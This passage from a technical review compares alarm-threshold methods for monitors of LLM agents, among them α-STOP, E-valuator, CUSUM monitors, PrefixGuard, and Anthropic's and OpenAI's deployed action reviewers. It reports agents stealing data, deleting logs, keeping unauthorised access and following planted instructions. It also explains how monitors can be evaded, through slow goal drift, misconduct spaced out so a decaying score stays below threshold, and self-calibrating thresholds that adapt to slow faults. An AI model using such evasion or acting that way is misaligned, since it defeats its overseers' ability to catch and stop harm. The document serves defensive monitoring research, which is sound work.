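Baidya and colleagues' method, α-STOP, replaces the threshold with a neural network that decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. The network receives the current failure probability, the elapsed time, a simpler failure estimate, the ten strongest pieces of evidence so far, and an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the text of the run). It first learns to imitate a tuned threshold and then improves by reinforcement learning.

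The network also receives a number α between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between accuracy and speed. The penalty for a wrong decision is α, and each step of waiting adds a penalty of (1 − α)/T, where T is a fixed length close to that of the longest runs. With α = 0.8 and T = 50, each step adds 0.004. Waiting another 20 steps therefore adds 0.08, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a wrong decision by more than 10 percentage points.

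This penalty for waiting also applies to successful runs. With α = 0.4, the penalty is 0.60 for staying silent throughout a successful 50-step run and 0.41 for a false alarm at step 1. A low α therefore makes a false alarm score better than silence, so a developer who wants to avoid false alarms has to keep α well above 0.5.

Baidya and colleagues compared α-STOP with a constant threshold, FIRMBOUND's thresholds from backward induction, and ALERT (*Alert*, 2025). ALERT also learns when to stop by reinforcement learning, but keeps this decision separate from the classifier. All four methods used the same failure probability. The table adds ALERT and α-STOP to the earlier hypervolume results, where higher is better. It also includes a reduced version of α-STOP that receives only α, the failure probability and the elapsed time.

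| Dataset | Constant threshold | ALERT | FIRMBOUND | α-STOP, probability and time only | α-STOP, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support conversations | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.669 | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| Appointment booking (BETOLD) | 0.511 | 0.361 | 0.410 | 0.408 | 0.584 |
| Conversations asking for donations | 0.675 | 0.585 | 0.609 | 0.708 | 0.757 |
| Agents using apps (AppWorld) | 0.712 | 0.680 | 0.701 | 0.719 | 0.744 |
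| Agents in a text-based household (ALFWorld) | 0.887 | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.896 |

The full version of α-STOP is best on all five datasets, but most of its advantage over the constant threshold comes from the richer inputs and not from timing. A reduced version that receives only the probability and the elapsed time gains less than half as much on four datasets and does much worse than the constant threshold on appointment booking. On the two agent datasets, the reduced version beats the constant threshold by 0.007 and 0.002, well within the margin of error. Adding just the embedding to the reduced version raises its result on AppWorld to 0.744, the same as with all inputs. The network seems to gain mainly by processing the run again and improving on the failure estimate.

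The weak effect of timing is less surprising because the failure probability already accounts for elapsed time. If that probability is accurate and the relative harm of each kind of error stays the same, there is little theoretical reason to adjust the threshold further, except for the value of waiting.

Training also made a large difference. ALERT needs a separate model for each balance between accuracy and speed, and Baidya and colleagues trained 11 of them. When they trained α-STOP as separate models too, it performed worse than the constant threshold on four of the five datasets. ALERT's poor results may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of training many separate models.

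Unlike the checks in Ruan and colleagues' method, α-STOP has no built-in limit on false alarms. A higher α generally leads to later alarms, but it doesn't correspond to any particular false-alarm rate. A developer who wants to stop at most 5% of successful runs would have to measure the rate at several values of α and choose one that meets the limit.

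## One threshold on accumulated evidence

In Baidya and colleagues' experiment, better inputs improved a stopping rule more than better timing did. This suggests keeping the threshold fixed and improving the score so that it accounts for elapsed time and everything the agent has done so far.

There is a strong case for using one threshold on accumulated evidence. As in the robot studies, setting the threshold from the highest score in each benign calibration run limits the run false-alarm rate. The developer has to estimate only one number, and doesn't need to line up calibration runs step by step or know how long a new run will last. An accurate score also removes most of the theoretical reason to change the threshold during a run, as noted for α-STOP.

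Most of the evidence below concerns task failure. The exceptions are *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, which studies agents that depart from the task a user authorised, and one test of a CUSUM monitor on unsafe runs.

### Turning a verifier's output into a likelihood ratio

*E-valuator* starts with a verifier, a model that reads the run after each step and estimates how likely it is to succeed. Low numbers are therefore the suspicious ones. The method splits a set of calibration runs with known outcomes into two halves and uses one half to build a new score:

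1. For each step t, train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the runs that reached that step. Its inputs are the verifier's numbers from step 1 to step t, and its output g_t is the estimated probability of success.
2. Calculate π, the share of all runs in this half that succeeded.
3. Convert the classifier's output into an estimated likelihood ratio:

M_t = [(1 − g_t)/g_t] × [π/(1 − π)]

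Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after step 4 the classifier estimates a 20% chance of success. M₄ is then 4 × 1.5, or 6.

The length of the run also counts as evidence, because the classifier for step 10 learns only from runs that reached that step, while π is calculated from all runs. If half of failing runs but only a tenth of successful ones reach step 10, M₁₀ is 5 even when the verifier's numbers are uninformative.

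### The cutoff and its guarantee

The other half of the calibration runs sets the threshold. The method records the largest M_t in each of the n successful runs, sorts these maxima, and uses the one in position k, where k is the smallest number for which

P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ

If new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold set from the calibration runs has a run false-alarm rate of at most α. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the rate is at most α + δ.

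For an overall target of 10%, *E-valuator* sets α to 9% and δ to 1%. With 100 successful runs, k is 98, so only two of the 100 maxima are above the threshold. The rule for conformal bands would allow nine, because it limits the false-alarm rate only on average over calibration sets. The stricter rule also needs at least 49 successful runs for a 10% target and 116 for a 5% target. With fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm.

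This guarantee holds for any score, even one that is useless for detecting failures. A likelihood ratio is a good choice because, in failing runs, the logarithm of the true ratio grows on average at least as fast as that of any other e-process. The true ratio should therefore reach a given threshold early.

### Results on six datasets

The experiments covered three mathematics and three question-answering datasets. Two of the three agents called tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. The table gives the results on HotpotQA for a target false-alarm rate of 40%.

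| Score | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | From calibration maxima | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's raw number | From calibration maxima | 36% | 12% |
| Verifier's raw number | Alarm below 0.40 | 84% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/α, lowered at random at the last step | 84% | 41% |

The raw number with a calibrated threshold detected fewer than half as many failures as the likelihood ratio, but it also used much less of its false-alarm allowance. If scores were normally distributed with equal variance, moving its threshold until it stopped 31% of successful runs would raise its detection rate to about 63%. The likelihood ratio's advantage would then shrink from 42 percentage points to roughly 15.

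The unused allowance may come from tied probabilities. The verifier on HotpotQA was Claude Haiku 3.5, which wrote its probability as text and probably gave the same round numbers to many runs. If many successful runs share the same lowest probability, a threshold has to stop all of them or none.

A limit of 40% is too loose for most uses, but the pattern held at other limits. On all six datasets, *E-valuator* detected at least as many failures as any other rule that stayed within the limit. It also raised alarms sooner. With a 30% limit on MATH, a set of competition problems, failing runs lasted an average of 5.5 steps before an alarm, compared with at least 6.8 for the other rules.

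The savings were less impressive. In one comparison on MATH, the method used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved as many tokens and left accuracy at about 48%.

### Why the theoretical cutoff can fail

Ville's inequality lets a monitor use a threshold of 1/α without calibration runs if it has the true likelihood ratio, but the classifiers only estimate that ratio. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and the true chance of success given the scores is 10%. The true ratio is then 9, below the threshold of 20 for α = 5%. If the classifier puts the chance of success at 2%, the estimated ratio is 49 and the monitor raises an alarm. Such errors can push the average ratio in successful runs above 1, and the inequality then no longer applies.

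*E-valuator* tested a variant that keeps the threshold at 1/α until the last step, then multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1. This allows more detections, and the guarantee still holds with the true ratios. With estimated ratios, the variant exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six datasets. A threshold set from calibration maxima avoids this problem because the same classifiers score the successful calibration runs and the new runs. Poor estimates then lower the detection rate but do not push false alarms above the limit.

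Making the verifier's probability accurate doesn't limit false alarms either. *E-valuator* gives the example of an accurate verifier that puts the chance of success at 0.5% for 99% of runs and at 50% for the rest. An alarm set to stop runs below 1% would stop every run in the larger group, including nearly half of all successful runs. A constant threshold on an accurate probability can still minimise expected harm, as shown earlier, but a developer who wants a particular false-alarm rate has to measure that rate.

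### Time inside the score

As with FailFast, a constant threshold on the final score amounts to a threshold on the raw score that changes from step to step. Each step has its own classifier, so a verifier's output of 0.4 might raise an alarm at step 8 but not at step 2. *E-valuator* is therefore good evidence against a constant threshold on raw scores. It did not compare constant and time-varying thresholds on the likelihood ratio, so it can't show which is better.

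Separate classifiers also need enough data at every step, but few runs reach the late steps, where the classifier has the most inputs. After the last step where the calibration runs include both outcomes, the method reuses that step's classifier. With only 100 labelled runs on MATH, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on average, but it and the detection rate both varied more between random splits.

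### CUSUM and the time left after a failure begins

A CUSUM makes the score reflect earlier steps without a classifier for each step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a CUSUM monitor that learns only from healthy runs. A small recurrent network predicts the agent's next step using the text of its output, its token probabilities, and details such as which tool it calls. The monitor measures how far the actual step is from the prediction, relative to the usual error, and feeds the result into a separate CUSUM for each of the three kinds of data. The largest sum is the score. The threshold is constant and is set from the maximum scores of healthy runs.

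Dubey compared this monitor with a memoryless detector that measures only how unusual the current step is. The test used 1,002 runs with inserted failures, such as loops, repeated tool errors and changes of goal. The CUSUM monitor detected 645 of them and the memoryless detector 429. The gap depended on how many steps remained after the failure began:

| Steps after the failure began | CUSUM's advantage in detection rate |
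|---|---|
| At most 3 | 0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.14 |
| 9 or more | 0.40 |

This would be expected from a score that needs several steps to build up. But the two monitors differ in more than memory. Dubey attributes most of the advantage over simpler designs to keeping separate sums for the three kinds of data, so a problem in one isn't diluted by the others. The growth of the gap is better evidence for accumulation than its size. On two datasets of short runs, a memoryless detector ranked runs better than the CUSUM monitor, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 on one and 0.67 compared with 0.56 on the other.

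Monitors often have little time to detect a failure. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected runs by teams of agents on mathematics, coding and research tasks. In each failed run, they marked the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction could still have led to success. When Dubey applied the monitors to these runs, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of that error, and neither monitor detected any of them. Of the 7% with at least nine steps left, the CUSUM monitor detected 51% and the memoryless one 17%. Overall, the CUSUM monitor detected only 5% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, partly because its threshold did not suit the new agents.

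In one test, Dubey used the CUSUM monitor to detect misconduct and other unsafe behaviour in 604 runs from ATBench, a benchmark of agent safety. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.78, while a memoryless detector did no better than chance. Accumulation only helps if the monitor's inputs contain evidence of the problem. The monitor caught about half of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

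A CUSUM can also miss slow drift, the kind of problem it is meant to catch. If the agent's goal changes gradually, each step is close to what the previous steps predict, so the surprise at each step stays below the allowance that the CUSUM subtracts, and the sum never grows. Dubey found that every monitor based on step-by-step surprise missed slow goal drift, while the CUSUM monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of five datasets.

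### A learned memory with a constant threshold

A recurrent network can also learn which information to retain. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one to estimate after each step the probability that a run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. They set a constant threshold from the highest estimate in each successful calibration run, allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. The runs came from four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service, the use of written skills, and command-line work.

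Averaged over all the horizons tested, the monitor detected between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The average warning time was 15% to 39% of the run's length, counting undetected failures as zero. The table compares the shortest horizon with a monitor that predicts failure at any later time.

| Benchmark | Failures detected, within 3 steps → at any time | Warning time as a share of the run | Successful runs with a false alarm |
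|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% → 66% | 0.04 → 0.40 | 7.4% → 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% → 88% | 0.17 → 0.55 | 12.3% → 10.8% |
| SkillsBench | 74% → 70% | 0.06 → 0.56 | 9.0% → 10.1% |
| TerminalBench | 96% → 88% | 0.22 → 0.62 | 9.5% → 10.9% |

Changing what the score predicts made the alarm go off much earlier with the same threshold rule. On TerminalBench, the average warning came earlier by 40% of the run, and the detection rate fell by 8 percentage points. A high detection rate alone would be misleading, because the alarms can still come late. A simple anomaly detector caught every failure on three of the benchmarks, but on average with less than a tenth of the run left.

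The early warnings may partly reflect the task rather than the agent's behaviour. Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, and the runs came from 39 language models of different abilities. A monitor can predict failure early by identifying a hard task or a weak model, but that would do little to help detect misconduct. Huang and colleagues also didn't test a time-varying threshold on the same scores.

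### Automata that never raised an alarm

A constant threshold can fail completely when the score has too few distinct values. Huang and colleagues also built automata, monitors that move between a small number of states during a run. Each state has a fixed risk, and the sequence of states behind a warning is easier to inspect than a network's internal numbers. The researchers trained 48 automata directly from records of the agents' steps, with a maximum of 8 to 64 states. At a 10% budget, 25 of them never raised an alarm on any test run, including all 12 on WebArena.

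This was because successful runs often visited the highest-risk state. The same thing happened on WebArena with automata that Huang and colleagues built by merging similar histories. The budget allowed at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs to score above the threshold, but between 15 and 62 of them reached the highest-risk state. Any threshold low enough to raise an alarm in that state would have exceeded the budget, so the threshold had to be above every possible score.

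These automata still ranked risky moments almost as well as the recurrent network, so poor separation was not the problem. The network's maxima were nearly all different, which let the threshold fall between them. A developer could break the ties in an automaton with a second signal, such as how long the run has been in the top state. On SkillsBench, using more states in the merged automata reduced the number of silent monitors from 13 of 24 to 1.

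### Weak deviations that add up

The main argument for accumulating evidence of misconduct is that weak signals can add up, as in the earlier volume-slider example. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* tested nine measures of single steps on runs in which an agent used ordinary tools to steal data, delete logs or keep unauthorised access. The best combination of measure and evaluator model had an AUROC of 0.73.

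When a language model instead judged each step against the agent's authorised role, the user's goal and the available evidence, the AUROC rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. But this test used only the most deviant step of each run and did not add up evidence across steps, so the improvement came from judging each step in the context of the task rather than from accumulation.

The live monitor does accumulate. It combines the three judgments into a deviation u_t, which is near zero for an ordinary step, and updates a running total:

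s_t = 0.85 · s_{t−1} + u_t

The monitor raises an alarm when the latest step's deviation, u_t, reaches 0.75 or the running total, s_t, reaches 0.65. Some rules based on recent trends can also raise an alarm. Three consecutive steps with a deviation of 0.30 give totals of 0.30, 0.56 and 0.77, so the alarm comes at the third. The single-step threshold makes no difference at these settings. The total is never smaller than the latest deviation, so any deviation that reaches 0.75 also puts the total above 0.65.

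The monitor used the same thresholds on all three benchmarks. With the two larger of three evaluator models, its F1 for detecting drift was above 93% on each benchmark, and at least 95.8% of benign runs raised no alarm. But there were only 80 benign runs, and the runs averaged eight steps. The total makes no allowance for the small deviations that a benign run might produce, so false alarms become more likely as runs get longer. If every benign step had a deviation of 0.10, the total would pass 0.65 at step 23, and every longer run would raise a false alarm.

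Detection was much worse, with a median F1 of 18%, when an agent appeared to make progress without completing the task or kept working after finishing it. On tasks that are mostly reading and reasoning, nothing visible marks completion, so a careful agent's extra checking looks much like pointless work.

### Judges called at every step

Some monitors give only a verdict, "continue" or "alarm", at each step. They produce no score to accumulate, so one mistaken alarm is enough to stop a run. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such monitors raised an alarm on runs that had succeeded and contained no decisive error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the general-purpose model that located errors most accurately, did so on 43.2% of these runs, and models with 3 to 4 billion parameters did so on nearly all of them.

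For a run of ten steps with independent checks, a run false-alarm rate of 43.2% corresponds to a step false-alarm rate of only 5.5%. Requiring two alarms in a row would then reduce the run false-alarm rate to under 3%, but would delay detection by one step. The real reduction would be smaller, since a judge that is wrong about one step will often be wrong about the next.

Zhang and colleagues reduced false alarms by training the judge instead. They showed a 7-billion-parameter model pairs of transcripts that differed by one step, only one of which contained the decisive error, and rewarded it for identifying the right step and agent. Its run false-alarm rate was 2.4%, and it located the exact error in 59.5% of failed runs, compared with 54.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Better verdicts can therefore remove much of the need to accumulate evidence. However, the training and test runs came from the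 same collection, in which many failures were made by inserting an error into a successful run. The separate benchmark contained only failed runs, so it couldn't test whether false alarms stay rare outside that collection.

### Sudden harm and late changes

An accumulated score can react too slowly to a single harmful action, depending on how much one step can add. A likelihood ratio can pass any threshold in one step if the evidence is strong enough, but many scores have a maximum. If scores can't exceed 1, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.3 rises by at most 0.7 per step. Starting from zero, it needs at least three steps to reach a threshold of 2.0, and by then the agent may have sent a payment or deleted files.

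A developer can add a second constant threshold on the single-step score and divide the false-alarm budget between the two. For example, allowing 4% for the accumulated score and 1% for single steps keeps the total at or below 5%. The benefit depends on how often the two thresholds detect different problems. In Dubey's test, the memoryless detector caught 57 failures that the CUSUM monitor missed, so using both could have raised detection from 64% to at most 70%, before adjusting the thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate the same. The benefit could be much larger for misconduct that takes only one action.

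Old evidence can also hide a late change, as it did for the likelihood ratio calculated from step 1 in the earlier example. Suppose the monitor instead averages the suspicion scores of all steps so far, and the threshold is 0.30. If the scores rise from 0.1 to 0.6 after step 10, the average reaches the threshold 7 steps later. If they rise after step 50, it takes 34 steps. The classifiers in *E-valuator* can learn to give recent scores more weight, but only if enough calibration runs went wrong late.

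Reducing the weight of old evidence solves this problem, but an agent could then avoid detection by spacing out its misconduct, even if the threshold never moves. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, a deviation loses half its weight in about four steps. An agent that deviates by 0.50 at every tenth step, and not at all in between, never brings the total above 0.63, just below the threshold, however long it continues. If deviations lost weight more slowly, the monitor would catch this pattern, but the score would also accumulate more of the harmless deviations in a benign run.

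A constant threshold on evidence also doesn't account for changes in how harmful an error would be. If a miss before an irreversible action would be ten times as harmful as usual, a developer can multiply the likelihood ratio by ten there. The developer has to do the same in the calibration runs, so that their maxima reflect the extra false alarms this causes.

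## Whether calibrated thresholds hold on new agents, tasks and run lengths

The limits on false alarms in the previous sections assume that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. But developers replace the model behind an agent, give it new tools and set it longer tasks. Most tests of whether thresholds hold after such changes concern task failure. The exceptions below are a test on planted instructions, one collection of unsafe runs, and the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use every day.

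### From one model to another

Dubey calibrated the CUSUM monitor on healthy runs by Qwen2.5-7B and then used it on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, with matched tasks, tools and inserted failures. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy Llama runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

A new threshold alone could not have achieved this, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Recalibration here also refitted the network that predicts the agent's next step. A network fitted to one model's runs probably makes large errors on almost every step by another model, healthy or not. Refitting takes less than two seconds, so most of the effort goes into collecting healthy runs.

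Recalibration was not always enough. On a smaller Qwen model, the transferred monitor again performed at chance, but it reached only 0.556 after recalibration, so the failures themselves may have been hard to detect. Dubey also ran agents at a high temperature, which makes their output more random. A monitor calibrated at that temperature still raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

The threshold did not hold on the *AgentForesight* runs, although the monitor still ranked them reasonably well. Its AUROC was 0.745, but it detected only 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget. If scores were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUROC would allow a detection rate of about 24% at an actual false-alarm rate of 5%. As noted earlier, part of the gap comes from failed runs that ended soon after the error. On the unsafe runs from ATBench, the monitor had a similar AUROC but detected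 31%, so a developer could not have predicted either detection rate from the AUROC.

Dubey also wrote checks that have no threshold to transfer. One recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the agent's tool results. On the original model, the checks raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor raised 11. On Llama, they caught all 110 failures with no false alarms, although only 10 runs were healthy. Such checks work only where software can recalculate the right answer or list the steps a task requires.

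### Confidence in the outcomes of unfamiliar agents

A predictor trained on many agents may transfer better than one trained on a single model. Cao (2026) tested this in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, using 4,989 coding runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified. For each model, Cao trained a predictor on the other nine and stopped a run as soon as the predicted probability of success or failure reached 95%. This rule stopped 2,822 runs.

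| Prediction | Runs stopped | Average confidence | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,465 | 97% | 95% |
| Failure | 357 | 96% | 85% |

Of the 52 wrong failure predictions, 25 were for Gemini 3 Pro, whose recorded runs all counted as successes. Excluding that model raises the share of correct failure predictions to 92%.

Cao then tested whether the errors differed widely between models. For each of the 45 pairs of models, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight models and used it to score both. After adjustment for each model's success rate, the typical difference in overconfidence within a pair was 1.8 percentage points for success and 3.9 for failure. Both are below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as evidence of a broad problem.

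Two large errors persisted whichever other model Cao left out. Success predictions for GPT-5 mini were overconfident by about 14 points, and failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11. Raising the threshold from 90% to 97.5% widened the gap for GPT-5 mini from 11 points to 17. Good average results across ten agents are therefore weak evidence that a threshold will work for a new one.

Cao looked for the same two errors on TerminalBench, using predictors trained on other models' runs there. For GPT-5 mini, no success prediction reached 95%. For Claude Opus 4.6, 36 of 45 failure predictions were right, but the uncertainty was too large to show whether the earlier error recurred. Cao did not test recalibration.

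### New tasks for the same agent

A threshold can also fail when the agent stays the same. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. A probe used the agent's activations just after it received such a result to predict whether the agent would follow the instructions. Following them is closer to misconduct than to task failure. Gao set the threshold on 100 cases and tested it on cases built from different user tasks. Each case included up to ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm.

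The threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7%, or 14 of 75 cases. A rate this high would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same conditions. The threshold for a 5% rate gave no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 unsafe cases. A second version of the probe, with an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, caught none of them.

Thresholds kept false-alarm rates below their targets in another of Gao's tests, which involved predicting whether a model would refuse a request. On 762 requests absent from the training data, the rate was 1.8% for a 5% target and 6.4% for a 10% target, but these requests came from the same benchmark as the training data.

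*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) has a more extreme example. It set a text-similarity guardrail's threshold so that there were no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. If these were independent samples of future replies, the true false-alarm rate would be below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On new request templates and source formats, the rate was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. The higher threshold also reduced detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Since the templates and formats changed together, the test can't show which caused the false alarms.

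Calibrated thresholds don't always perform this much worse when conditions change. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that predict when machines need maintenance. With a 5% target, its false-alarm rate averaged 2.1% to 3.4% on simulated machines like those in the calibration data. When the new machines switched between operating regimes and the calibration machines had not, the average rose to 4.0%, which was still under the target because it had started well below it. One of ten repetitions reached 6.1%.

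### Few runs reach the late steps

All of these tests used thresholds that did not depend on the step number. A time-varying threshold can go wrong in more ways because it requires more numbers. A constant threshold is one number, while separate cutoffs for 80 steps are 80 numbers, and a conformal band over those steps needs 80 averages, 80 spreads and a height.

Cutoffs for late steps are the least certain because fewer runs reach them. Suppose a developer has 200 benign runs, of which 10 reach step 80, and wants a cutoff at each step that 5% of the benign runs that reach it exceed. At step 1, the cutoff is the tenth-highest of 200 scores. At step 80, 5% of ten runs is half a run, so the best available cutoff is the highest score. The last column shows the range that would contain the true false-alarm rate at that step in 90% of calibration sets of this size.

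| Step | Benign runs that reach it | Cutoff | Expected false-alarm rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Tenth-highest score | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| 80 | 10 | Highest score | 9% | 0.5% to 26% |

One odd run among the ten could raise the late cutoff enough that the monitor would miss most misconduct. Certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes 59 runs, as in the earlier table. If one run in 20 reaches step 80, the developer would need about 1,180 benign runs to get 59 that reach it.

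Limits on misses have the same problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that with n labelled violations, a conformal rule can't guarantee a miss rate below about 1/(n + 1) unless it blocks everything. With ten examples of misconduct at step 80, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is about 9%. The paper also warns that changes in conditions within a run can invalidate the guarantee.

The runs that reach step 80 are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose all ten are database migrations, which normally score about 0.5 at that point, while routine bug fixes score about 0.2 and end by step 40. The cutoff at step 80 might then be 0.7. If a slower agent is still fixing a routine bug at step 80, a score of 0.6 is far above normal for that task but raises no alarm. Adding more migrations to the calibration set would make the cutoff more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

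Like the robot that had to repeat a grasp, a slower agent can trigger false alarms because it reaches each phase of its task at steps whose thresholds were set for another phase.

Longer runs are a problem for both constant and time-varying thresholds. If a constant threshold has a 5% per-run false-alarm rate on 50-step runs, and blocks of 50 steps are independent, its rate on 150-step runs is 14%. A time-varying threshold calibrated on 50-step runs has no value for step 51, so the developer has to guess how to extend it.

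### Making late thresholds more reliable

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by sharing data between steps. Pooling the scores from neighbouring steps helps less than it seems to, because it adds many scores but few runs. Suppose each of the ten runs contributes 20 scores, and scores within a run have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating an average, the 200 scores are then worth only

200/(1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 12

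independent ones.

Smoothing fits a simple curve to the average benign score. A straight line has only two parameters, and all 200 runs help estimate them. Smoothing suits scores that rise steadily as the transcript grows, but not scores that jump when the agent starts a new kind of work. The late end of the curve may also reflect the harder tasks still running by then, as in the migration example. The developer still has to choose how far above the curve to set the threshold, as with a conformal band.

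Using broad stages requires no assumption about the shape of the trend. For example, one threshold could cover steps 1 to 20, another steps 21 to 60, and a third step 61 onwards. If 30 of the 200 runs reach step 61, the last threshold depends on the maximum scores of 30 runs instead of ten scores at one step. The drawback is that the threshold stays the same within a stage and then jumps at the next, so the same score can raise an alarm at step 60 but not at step 61.

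None of these methods helps if the new agent's scores differ from the old one's. The developer then needs new benign runs, but not necessarily enough to re-estimate the threshold at every step. The developer can keep the old curve and reset only its height, using each new run's largest excess over the curve. Nineteen new benign runs are enough for a 5% limit on average, even if none of them reaches step 80, provided they are a fair sample of the agent's future work. This restores the limit on false alarms, but not detection if the curve has the wrong shape or, as in Dubey's test on Llama, the scores no longer rank runs correctly.

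A monitor that runs continuously can also recalibrate its own threshold. Suppose the threshold rises by 0.095 after each alarm and falls by 0.005 after each check without one. The two movements balance when 5% of checks raise an alarm, so the alarm rate returns to 5% after most changes in conditions. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) points out that this mechanism also adapts to slow faults. If misconduct pushes scores up by 0.001 per check, an alarm rate of 6% raises the threshold just as fast. After 300 checks, the threshold is 0.3 higher and the alarm rate still looks normal. It is safer to recalibrate at chosen times, on runs that reviewers have confirmed are benign.

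These comparisons are based on arithmetic, not experiments with agents. They favour a constant threshold or a smooth trend with few parameters when few runs reach the late steps, and a more detailed threshold only when hundreds of benign runs reach them.

### Monitors in everyday use

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for monitors that check coding agents for dangerous actions, so this evidence concerns misconduct. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the filter flags. Anthropic reports these results:

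| | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overstepping missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. At Gusto, a company that uses the system, Anthropic found that about 10% of sessions included a block. Some of those blocks were correct, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower.

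OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox (a restricted environment), and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests, so it wrongly denied at most 0.9%. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

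Both systems also limit the number of denials. Claude Code's limits are three in a row and a total of twenty per session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes limits of three in a row and ten within the last 50 reviews. Codex counts denials within one turn, which is the agent's work on a single user message.

Run length affects the two rules differently. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a benign Claude Code session would accumulate 20 false blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, so longer sessions are more likely to reach the total limit. OpenAI's window covers at most 50 reviews, so at a denial rate of 0.9% it contains fewer than one denial on average, however long the turn lasts. Few sessions today are probably long enough for this difference to matter.

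Other monitors review runs without blocking actions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's internal system covered tens of millions of coding runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level in real use. The moderate-severity alerts amount to fewer than one per 10,000 runs, but this is not a false-alarm rate because some alerts were correct. OpenAI has since added misalignment monitoring to all tool use in its public deployment of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its own after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

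According to their published descriptions, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review decide on each action and apply limits based on earlier denials. The descriptions do not mention a threshold that depends on the step number, but companies may leave such details out, so the omission is not evidence that their monitors use constant thresholds.
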